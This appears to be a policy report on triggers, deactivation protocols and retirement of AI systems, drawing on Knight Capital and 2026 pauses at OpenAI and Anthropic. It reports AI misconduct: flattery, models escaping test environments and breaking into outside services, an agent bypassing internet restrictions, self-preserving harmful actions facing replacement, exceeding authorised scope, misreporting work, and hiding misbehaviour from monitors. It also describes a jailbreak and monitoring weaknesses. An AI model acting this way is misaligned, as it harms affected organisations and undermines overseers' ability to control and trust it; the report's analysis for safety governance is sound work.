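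The period when the evidence is unclear needs a deadline, as does the benefits agency's milder measure. A developer could list the measures that apply during that period, allow 30 days for a decision, and treat the threshold as crossed if nobody has decided by then. OpenAI's 25 days would have met that deadline.

### Harm with no clear moment to act

Some harm develops too slowly to set off an alarm. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of job losses that leave a critical industry more vulnerable. No single day's losses would justify withdrawing a model, and if ten companies' models contribute to the losses, withdrawing one may change little.

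A badly chosen baseline can hide a large change. Suppose a company tracks the share of users who talk to its chatbot for more than four hours a day, and has promised to act if the share rises by 10% in a month. If the share rises by 5% every month, it will be 80% higher after a year, but the trigger will never fire. If the company had compared each month with the starting level, the trigger would have fired in the second month.

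A test can also miss harm that affects only a tiny share of users. Suppose an update leads one user in 100,000 to a serious crisis each week. A week-long trial with 50,000 users would have a 61% chance of producing no cases, and a single case would look like a coincidence. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, so the same rate there would mean 5,000 people a week.

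### Indicators that lose their meaning

An indicator can stop working once people or models have a reason to improve the score. Economists call this Goodhart's law. If the benefits agency judged its caseworkers by how few errors they found, they would soon find fewer, even if the number of errors stayed the same.

Test scores for AI models can lose their meaning without any intent to deceive. Astra scored 100% on a test of its ability to exploit known software flaws. A perfect score can't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test, and OpenAI also worried that the test material might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. A developer that ties a trigger to a named test should say who may replace the test and how they will set the new threshold.

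A low number of observed incidents can also be ambiguous. METR found some reassurance in GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI could also detect worse tendencies. If later models appear to misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. METR believes that finding out whether a model is safe or hiding its misbehaviour would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

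Developers can at least avoid training models to hide. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends keeping a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that reward it, because the model might otherwise learn to write reasoning that scores well. OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds for blocking those models.

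On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed basing shared industry thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer close to a threshold could therefore make a model more capable by improving its reasoning, without changing its perplexity. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code.

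### Catch-all clauses and human discretion

The simplest remedy is a clause that lets staff stop a system for a reason not on the list. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches based on "qualitative signals" even when the A/B tests look good. But it could already have held back the April update and chose not to. OpenAI also didn't specify in its promise how many testers must object, or how strongly.

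Broad conditions meant to cover unforeseen events have been hard to invoke in company takeovers. Merger contracts commonly let the buyer withdraw after a "material adverse change" in the company it is buying. But the buyer has to prove that the change was serious enough, and Delaware's courts, which hear many of these disputes, did not let a buyer withdraw on that ground until 2018.

A catch-all clause is more likely to work if it changes what happens by default. A developer could require that when two expert testers record a concern, the launch is postponed until a named person has investigated it and written an explanation. Under that rule, someone would have had to ask GPT-4o's testers what felt off, and might then have tested for flattery. The rule would also delay some sound updates.

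Human discretion worked better with the long-running model of July 2026, which OpenAI paused over failures that its tests had not covered. Only a limited group of staff was using that model, so pausing it caused little disruption. The GPT-4o testers had only an impression to weigh against favourable results, and the update was already finished. Two cases can't prove much, but they suggest giving people discretion early, when stopping a system disrupts little, and over small measures as well as full shutdowns. The benefits agency could let any caseworker who sees an unlisted harm send all the tool's decisions to staff for two days while the duty manager investigates.

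### Expiry dates

If permission to run a system ends on a fixed date, nobody has to detect a failure for the system to stop. This suits harms that build up slowly, because the people deciding whether to renew the permission can compare current conditions with those on the day the system started.

OpenAI has review dates, which are weaker than expiry dates. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to reconsider its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and it assesses the framework itself at least once a year. If a review is late or finds nothing, the model keeps running, whereas an expiry date would end access if the review were late.

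An expiry date does not help with a sudden failure. GPT-4o's flattering version was in use for only a few days, but a six-month permit would have let it run until October. Renewals can also become a formality, especially if the people who run the system write the renewal report. The agency could reduce that risk by requiring a new check of past decisions for each renewal.

### Reversing the burden of proof

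The most ambitious remedy is to require developers to justify running a system, rather than letting it run until something stops it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. If a company may proceed only with an accepted safety case, missing evidence is a reason to stop.

OpenAI's September proposal on safety documentation would apply this rule to training runs. The documentation would cover the model's alignment training, the barriers that contain it and how its behaviour is monitored. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, another employee would then write a dissenting report. That employee would look for holes in the argument and estimate the risk independently, and the training team would have to reply. Senior reviewers, including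 the head of safety and the chief scientist, would each have a veto.

The proposal also requires a plan to pause all affected runs if a new problem could undermine the safety case. This makes doubt about any premise of the case a trigger. Suppose the case relies on the claim that a model can't reach the internet. If an engineer finds a way for it to connect, the run should pause, even if the model has never used it and nobody has imagined what the model might do online. An ordinary list of triggers would need a separate entry for each kind of harm that could follow.

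A safety case can still leave out a hazard that its writers didn't consider. A weak case for the GPT-4o update could have cited the good test results and satisfied users. A stronger one would have given evidence that the update followed each principle in OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. Those rules discourage flattery, so the lack of a test for it would have been obvious. But OpenAI's September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and exclude deployment, so they wouldn't have required such a case for the release.

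OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity. By 18 November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, didn't know whether the guidelines would be enough, but thought fully carrying them out would put the company "miles ahead" of where it was.

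### Who judges the safety case

Giving each reviewer a veto, as OpenAI does, is much stronger than a majority vote. If three reviewers each had a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, and their judgements were independent, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time. But OpenAI's reviewers read the same document and all work for the company, so they may all miss the same flaw, and the chance of spotting it could be much closer to 50%. Vetoes also block good cases. If each reviewer wrongly rejected one good case in ten, together they could block up to 27% of them if their errors were independent.

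Outside judges would have fewer conflicts of interest, but the institutions they would need barely exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) examined a regulatory framework that OpenAI had proposed to policymakers, and found its measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessment bodies much less developed than other parts of the plan. OpenAI's own guidelines do give internal overseers access to the safety cases, and give auditors enough access to check them. OpenAI also accepts that any shared standard will require some judgement.

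Confirmation bias affects both inside and outside judges. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who must show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook signs that it isn't. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case that engineers had drawn up for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 had missed the dangers that led to the fire. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about 30 years.

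OpenAI's dissenting report is a sensible answer to this because OpenAI pays someone to look for the opposite conclusion. How well it works will depend on whether the dissenter can criticise the training team without damaging their career. A company could test this by planting a known flaw in a practice safety case and counting how many dissenters and reviewers find it.

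## Writing the protocol and carrying out the stop

When a trigger fires, someone has to stop the system, and the people who rely on it may need a replacement within minutes. A deactivation protocol is a document that specifies in advance who will stop the system, on what grounds and by which steps, and what will replace it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had no such document when its automated trading failed on 1 August 2012. Its software used no AI, but its staff faced a fast automated system with a fault they didn't understand. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) records what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

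Knight had installed new code on its order router, the program that sends customers' orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened at 9:30, orders meant for the new code triggered Power Peg instead. The function no longer counted the shares it had already traded, so the server kept sending orders. Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. It lost over $460 million, roughly $10 million a minute.

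From about 8:01 that morning, well before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". These were the first warnings, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to find the fault.

When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, and if they had grown at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million within the first second.

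Knight's technology team searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it was working correctly. The earlier version contained the fault, so those servers began running Power Peg too, which made the problem worse.

The team could have disconnected the router first and looked for the cause later. If the losses built up evenly, disconnecting after ten minutes would have saved about $360 million. But Knight had no procedures for a serious incident, and the SEC concluded that the firm's technicians had needed "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

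### Preparation

O'Brien and colleagues modelled their four-stage process (preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up) on NIST's guide to handling computer security incidents. They designed the process for frontier developers, but most of it also suits a hospital or a benefits agency. They recommend giving the whole process one owner, such as a security operations centre, a team that usually works round the clock.

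During preparation, the organisation writes down who does what. A large developer's response team would include engineers, security staff, lawyers, press officers, staff from the affected business units and outside experts. For each role, the protocol should name a deputy and list a phone number that someone answers at night.

The protocol should also specify when junior staff may act alone. In the night-time scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a 3% limit has already cut off most users, and the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader on duty consults the playbook and orders the full shutdown without further authorisation, because the risk is high and the cause unknown. Toyota lets any worker on a production line pause it by pulling a cord. Giving this many people the power to stop a system will cause more needless stops, so it works best when restarting is quick.

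Contracts have to permit the interruption. A developer that promises customers 99.9% availability can be offline for only about 43 minutes in a 30-day month before it breaks the agreement. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to agree on refund terms before release and to include an exception for dangerous faults, so that they don't feel pressed to restore a model too early. A deployer needs a contract that lets it suspend a tool without penalty and requires the supplier to help recover the deployer's records.

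The protocol also has to name a fallback for every user who could be harmed by losing the system, and fallbacks can fail. In the leaked-model scenario described earlier, the company under attack considers leaving approved customers connected, then cuts them off as well because the attackers could break into their accounts. O'Brien and colleagues add that for some decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, limiting the AI's role from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

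Human fallbacks often fail for lack of staff. Suppose the benefits agency's tool decides 3,000 claims a week, and a caseworker needs 20 minutes for each. Deciding them by hand would take 1,000 hours a week, or about 29 caseworkers working 35 hours each. An agency with only ten caseworkers to spare has to decide in advance which claims go first, such as those from families with an eviction date.

Staff need training for failures that nobody listed. For these, the protocol can provide general severity levels, temporary measures to use during an investigation, and a person to call.

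### Monitoring

Knight's 97 emails show why a protocol should list every signal that counts as an alert, who reads it and how soon. The list should include sources outside the organisation, because in the night-time scenario the developer first learns of the fault from customers' ratings and large clients' complaints.

Staff then sort the alerts into real incidents, false alarms, and approved activity such as security tests. They rank the real incidents by the harm they could do. O'Brien and colleagues describe an escalation path from an analyst to the head of the security operations centre, then to the company's head of information security.

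Every step on such a path takes time. If three people in turn each have 20 minutes to respond, a case can take an hour to reach somebody with the authority to stop the system. The analyst should therefore be able to impose a milder measure while waiting.

### Execution

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which limits the damage, from remediation, which fixes the cause. Knight tried remediation while the damage was still growing. A safer order for most systems would be:

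1. Start the fallback, or warn the users who need it, unless even a few minutes' delay is dangerous.
2. Cut the system off from whatever it acts on, such as a market or a patient list, but leave it installed.
3. Save the evidence: logs, settings, version number, the alerts, and a record of who did what and when.
4. Check the work that the system left half done, such as a payment run in which some people have received their money and others haven't.
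5. Send the notices.
6. Look for the cause.

Saving the evidence has to come before any repair, because a repair may overwrite it. Cutting the power is also a poor first choice, because it erases whatever the machines held only in working memory.

Security teams sometimes delay a stop to avoid alerting an intruder they are trying to identify. If the organisation wants that option, the protocol should specify who may approve the delay and how long it may last.

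The developer should first notify the users who could come to harm and tell them how to switch to the fallback, then notify other business customers. An email and a public announcement may be enough for individual subscribers. The developer should also alert the relevant government agencies, and other developers if their models might have the same fault. Lawyers can approve most of the wording months before a stop, leaving blanks for the time and the affected service.

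### Follow-up and restart conditions

After a stop, the organisation has to find out why the fault occurred and why its preparations missed it. Knight had an earlier chance to do this in October 2011, after one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders. The SEC criticised this response as too narrow.

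A vague restart condition leaves people arguing about whether the system is ready. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's current training delay is meant to better protect its model weights and raise its alignment standards, but neither aim comes with a measurement. However, Anthropic described the delay as a precaution that no incident had prompted, so it has no particular fault to repair.

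For a system that has failed, a restart condition should cover five points:

- **The cause.** Staff have found and fixed it, or have explained in writing why the system is safe to run without knowing it.
- **The test.** The system passes on the cases that led to the stop and on a fresh set. A repair can fix the known failures and leave similar ones in place.
- **The approver.** Somebody who doesn't run the system signs. For a model capable of catastrophic failure, O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" and, ideally, outside testers.
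- **The return.** The system comes back in stages, for example by handling one case in 20 for the first week.
- **The end date.** If the system has not passed by then, the organisation retires it. Otherwise a suspension can last for years while staff keep an unused system running.

The same conditions should apply to any older version that might replace the stopped system. In the night-time scenario, the company refuses to bring back earlier models until it knows whether they could behave the same way.

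### Retiring a system for good

Knight stopped using its Power Peg function in 2003 but left it on the servers, where other programs could still call it. In 2005 the firm moved the part that counted completed trades and didn't test Power Peg afterwards. The function ran again in 2012. Deleting it in 2003 would have prevented the episode.

An AI agent, which carries out tasks using other software, may have its own accounts, passwords and keys for other systems, and these can remain valid after the model is switched off. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which advises government bodies on technology, warns in its guidance on agents that slow decommissioning can lead to "lingering access" and unintended activity. The protocol should list every credential and the person who will cancel it.

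Other programs may also depend on the retired system. Anthropic's customers can download a record of their use, sorted by access key and model, to find which of their applications still call a model that is about to be retired. But a record that covers only the autumn won't show a program that runs once a year in April.

Requests to a retired Claude model fail. Requests to some retired Google models instead go to a newer model with different prices and behaviour, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). Rerouting keeps a service running, which may be fine for a shopping assistant. A benefits agency would be better off with an error message, because an untested new model could change who receives money.

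The organisation must keep enough records to explain old decisions, including the system's inputs and outputs and which version was running, because some of those decisions may need reopening. If the benefits agency's error rate rose from 2% to 3% and its weekly check took four weeks to catch the change, the tool would have decided 12,000 claims in that time and wrongly refused about 360, some 120 more than usual.

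Nobody can tell from a list which refusals are wrong, so caseworkers would have to recheck every one. If the tool refused 2,400 claims, that would take 800 hours at 20 minutes each. The agency would also need to accept late appeals, since some families will have missed the deadline.

### Australia's decommissioning standard

Few governments have published as much on this subject as Australia. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) covers an AI system from design to retirement, and its last three statements deal with decommissioning. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 40*, an agency must have a decommissioning plan that meets three criteria:

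- Criterion 142: define which components the agency will shut down, disable or reuse, and why.
- Criterion 143: analyse the effects on the agency's work, on other people and on its legal duties, and identify the alternatives needed to keep the service going.
- Criterion 144: tell employees, partners and users about the schedule, the reasons and the replacement.

These requirements are sound for a planned retirement, but they apply only after somebody has decided to retire the system. Statement 40 has no trigger, decision-maker or deadline. It doesn't require the agency to assign staff to the alternative service or to review past decisions.

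Some of the missing parts are elsewhere in the standard, but an official drafting a protocol would have to assemble it from at least five statements. Agencies must write and test continuity plans for critical systems, have a process for handling incidents, and ensure operators understand when, why and how to intervene. The standard also recommends alert thresholds and automatic rollback to the "last stable version" after a predefined critical failure. Knight's failed repair shows why staff should test that version before they need it.

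Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 41*, agencies must keep all records related to the system for future audits and inquiries, but they must also wipe its servers and make sure no data remains on cloud services. An addendum on AI agents, which the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced in June, also requires them to remove or repurpose each agent's logs. Staff who work quickly could delete records they are required to keep, so they need to copy the records to an archive before they start wiping.

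The standard distinguishes required criteria from recommended ones, but agencies are only "encouraged" to begin applying it, according to IDM's *Australian Agencies Get AI Governance Framework*.

### What Anthropic keeps of its retired models

Anthropic has made some of the most detailed public commitments on retiring commercial models. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model put into significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists.

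Before retiring a model, Anthropic interviews it about its development and use, and records any preferences it expresses about future models. The company includes the transcripts and its own analysis in a post-deployment report, but doesn't commit to acting on the preferences.

Anthropic said it took these steps partly because, in tests, some Claude models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The company also wanted to help users attached to particular models, as well as researchers, and was unsure whether models have interests that matter morally. Some critics object to retirement itself, including Fiora Starlight in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (2026).

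The first model to go through the full process was Claude Opus 3, in January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users kept access to the model, and that Anthropic gave it a newsletter for its essays after it asked for a way to share its reflections. Anthropic made no similar promise for other models, and acknowledged that an interview's context can bias a model's answers.

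The commitments were still in force in late November 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* links to them and promises customers at least 60 days' notice before a public model retires. Anthropic gave exactly 60 days' notice for Claude Opus 4.5, announcing on 23 November that the model would retire on 22 January. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate, so a model's status can differ between platforms. Anthropic has deprecated most models about a year after release, so a deployer that names a Claude model as its fallback should check that entry at least once a year.

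Preserving the weights lets investigators run the old model again to find out why it made a decision, and it lets the company undo a mistaken retirement. But somebody must guard the stored copy against theft for as long as the company exists. If a developer withdraws a model because it is dangerous, deleting it may be safer, and Anthropic's commitment to preserve weights has no stated exception for that case. The 60-day notice period is meant for routine replacement, so a customer would be unwise to count on it in an emergency.

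### A protocol for a hospital triage tool

The fictional Marlow Street Hospital uses an AI tool to suggest how urgently each emergency patient needs treatment. Its protocol fits on one page.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Triage tool, version 4.2. Suggests a level from 1 (treat at once) to 5 (can wait) for about 240 patients a day. |
| Hazard | A seriously ill patient waits too long because the tool's rating is too low. |
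| Triggers | (a) A patient rated 4 or 5 collapses in the waiting room. (b) The weekly recheck of 280 patients finds nine or more rated at least two levels too low. (c) Nobody has finished the recheck by noon on Monday. (d) A nurse or doctor sees a danger not listed here. |
| Who stops it | Nurse in charge of the shift, extension 4410. Deputy: senior emergency doctor, extension 4412. Neither needs permission. |
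| Default | If neither has decided within 10 minutes, the duty technician (extension 4420) switches the tool off. |
| Steps | 1. Nurse in charge announces the stop and opens the paper triage forms. 2. Technician blocks the tool's suggestions but leaves it installed. 3. Two doctors recheck everyone in the waiting room, starting with levels 4 and 5. 4. Technician saves the evidence before the supplier changes anything. |
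| Fallback | Nurses assign levels by hand. From 10 a.m. to midnight, the reserve triage nurse named on the rota joins the desk within 10 minutes, and the minor injuries clinic takes no new patients. After 24 hours, the staffing office fills the post from its on-call list. |
| Evidence | Patient data entered, the tool's ratings and the nurses' final ratings for the past 30 days; version and settings; times of each step. |
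| Notices | Within 15 minutes: emergency staff and ambulance control. Within an hour: medical director and supplier. Within a day: the regulator, or sooner if the law requires. |
| Past decisions | The clinical safety lead reviews every patient rated 4 or 5 since the last satisfactory recheck, and telephones those who may have gone home untreated. |
| Restart | The supplier has explained and fixed the cause. The tool passes on the failed cases and on 500 new records. The medical director and the clinical safety lead both sign. For seven days, nurses record their own rating before they see the tool's. |
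| If no restart | The hospital retires the tool after 60 days and cancels its accounts and access keys. |
| Rehearsals | Monthly: a call to all three extensions at 3 a.m. Quarterly: a 30-minute stop on a weekday morning. Yearly: an unannounced four-hour stop, including evidence and restart. |
| Review | The clinical safety lead corrects the protocol after each rehearsal. It expires after 12 months unless the medical director renews it. |

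The protocol bases staffing on the busiest hour, when 18 patients arrive. With the tool, a nurse spends two minutes on each patient, or 36 minutes in total, so one nurse is enough. By hand, each patient takes five minutes, or 90 minutes in total, so the desk needs two nurses. The protocol frees the second nurse by closing the minor injuries clinic to new patients.

Rechecking the patients in the waiting room is easy to overlook. Switching off the tool protects patients who arrive later, but people it has already misjudged may still be waiting. If there are 35 people in the room and each check takes three minutes, two doctors need just under an hour.

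Trigger (a) will sometimes stop a tool that is working properly, since patients can deteriorate without warning. The hospital accepts this because a needless stop takes a few hours of a nurse's time and causes some delays in the clinic. If the fallback had no staff, the same stop could be more dangerous than leaving the tool on.

Nurses who rely on the tool will also get slower and less accurate at triage. The hospital should have each of them triage by hand for one shift every month, with a reserve nurse present during rehearsals so that practice doesn't put patients at risk.

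### Signs that a protocol exists only on paper

An auditor can learn a good deal by asking the night shift who is allowed to stop the system, and then asking that person to show how. Other warning signs are:

- The contact list includes people who have left, or numbers that nobody answers after 6 p.m.
- The person with authority to stop the system has no login that would let them do it.
- The fallback is "staff will process cases manually", with no names, hours or estimate of the workload.
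- Alerts go to a shared mailbox that isn't part of anyone's job.
- The rollback version hasn't run for a year, or runs on machines the organisation has since replaced.
- The supplier's contract guarantees or demands continuous service and has no exception for a safety stop.
- The system may restart "when the issue is resolved".
- The protocol describes a version of the system that is no longer in use.
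- There are no rehearsal records, or the records show years of practice without a single problem. A real rehearsal nearly always turns up something, even if it is only a wrong telephone number.

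## How recent stops were decided

Between June and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped, paused or postponed work on AI systems at least nine times. A government order forced one of these stops, and the companies chose the others. Comparing them requires knowing what triggered each stop, whether anyone had written that condition down beforehand, who decided, what kept running, how long the stop lasted and what allowed a restart.

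### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order restricting foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Its other models remained available, so customers could switch to those.

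Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company later said that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards (quoted in MLex, *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that the researchers had used the model to get information about conducting a cyberattack.

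Anthropic objected that the software flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It also argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so regulators would essentially halt new releases across the industry if they withdrew models over narrow ones. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

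The first objection is good if its facts are right, because withdrawing Fable 5 prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But those facts come from Anthropic's own review, and officials had described their evidence to the company only verbally.

The argument about the whole industry is weaker, because a threshold could separate narrow jailbreaks from serious ones. For example, a rule could require withdrawal when a bypass gives attackers substantial help that no other public model offers. Anthropic had warned at launch that someone would probably find a much broader jailbreak eventually, but it did not say in its statement what kind of bypass would lead it to withdraw the model itself.

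Cutting off only foreign nationals would have been hard. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since a Canadian living in Ohio connects from an American one, and 2,000 bank employees might share one business account. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of users. Checking the nationality of hundreds of millions of people would be expensive and intrusive, and a developer might reasonably decide against it. The developer would then know that an order like this one means withdrawing the model from everyone, and could prepare the notices and fallbacks in advance.

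The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to selected government organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, 19 days after the company disabled it, and reached customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft soon afterwards. Mythos 5 went to US organisations first.

As part of its agreement with the government, Anthropic added safeguards that block some cybersecurity questions and pass them to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users then complained that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and restricted more of their coding. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding tasks would go to Opus 4.8, and promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests.

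Sending requests about one subject to another model is a much narrower response than withdrawing a model from everyone. It would not have satisfied the order of 12 June, which concerned who could use the models. But if these extra safeguards had been ready that evening, Anthropic could have offered them at once, and the negotiations might have been shorter.

### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

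In July, OpenAI models under test left their controlled environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. According to KTVU, Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. According to its 18 August account, it soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the paused work case by case. Some work resumed under the new controls, while the rest needed further changes. Stopping everything in a risky category and restarting each piece of work separately is slow, but nobody has to guess in the first hour which runs are dangerous.

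The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them against attack and extend its monitoring. OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, until 28 August, while it looked for evidence of good behaviour in smaller runs.

OpenAI said on 7 August that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The company would slow the model's development because it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and its Preparedness Framework required a slowdown until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, a significant number of research workloads were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment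 research first, which made sense because it needed that research to decide what else could restart.

The reason for the two-week training pause is less clear. In its August announcement, OpenAI cited Hugging Face, Astra, and rapid progress in its research. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. On 1 September, however, it said the pause came after the incident and included some of Astra's training. These statements are compatible, but they leave open whether OpenAI was following its written rule, responding to an emergency, or both. Recording the reason on the day of a stop would settle such questions.

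Smaller training runs and work on customer-facing products continued throughout. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting the delayed research.

OpenAI also built smaller stops into the version of Astra it released in September. It warned that these safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop a user's task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Such a false alarm inconveniences one user, whereas the only switch Anthropic could use in time with Fable 5 in June cut off everybody.

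### Anthropic's halts in July and August

Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. A week later it disclosed that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found three cases in which Claude broke into an outside organisation. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Customers kept their access to Claude.

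In mid-August, Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, Axios reported. Anthropic had halted its own external cyber evaluations nearly four weeks earlier. Its statement is consistent with that halt, because OpenAI had paused the training of models meant for release and Anthropic's halts were narrower. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's announcement of a "pause" could easily have missed that Anthropic had also stopped some of its work.

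Halting evaluations removes the danger that the tests create, but the developer then learns less about what its next model can do. If a company stops its cyber tests, it should also hold back any release that depends on their results. Otherwise the stop could make a dangerous release more likely.

### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed the company's restrictions on internet access. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, and a human reviewer acknowledged it. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff unsure whether they were supposed to stop it. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

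OpenAI had announced its 30-minute rule only a month earlier. If the rule covered this alert, staff stopped the run about two hours late. The failed automatic stop seems to have made things worse, because people who expect a machine to act can assume all is well when it doesn't. A protocol that relies on an automatic stop should therefore require staff to check that it has worked, and to stop the system themselves if it hasn't.

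OpenAI later extended the stop to all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. It explained that its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The incident had exposed a gap in the network restrictions. OpenAI's safety-case guidelines, published a few days later on 28 September, call for this kind of pause.

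Before restarting, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. This condition was much more specific than Microsoft's promise about Tay, although OpenAI didn't say how much red-teaming would be enough. The company also abandoned the model involved, even though training had already correctly penalised the behaviour.

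For the extra testing, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws that would have remained if the company had only repaired the original gap and restarted. OpenAI fixed the flaws, restricted internet access further and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity", which doesn't rule out a route that takes more effort.

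Training and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, counting from the day it stopped the single affected run. It announced the wider pause on Friday 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing its agents' behaviour on government websites, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). If the wider pause began that day, it lasted about six days.

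The public learned of the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

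### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model had fallen short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users. Jain said there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up when a task became difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting with difficult tasks.

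The decision was harder because the same persistence would have been a selling point. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. The company listened to them, whereas in April 2025 it had released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts.

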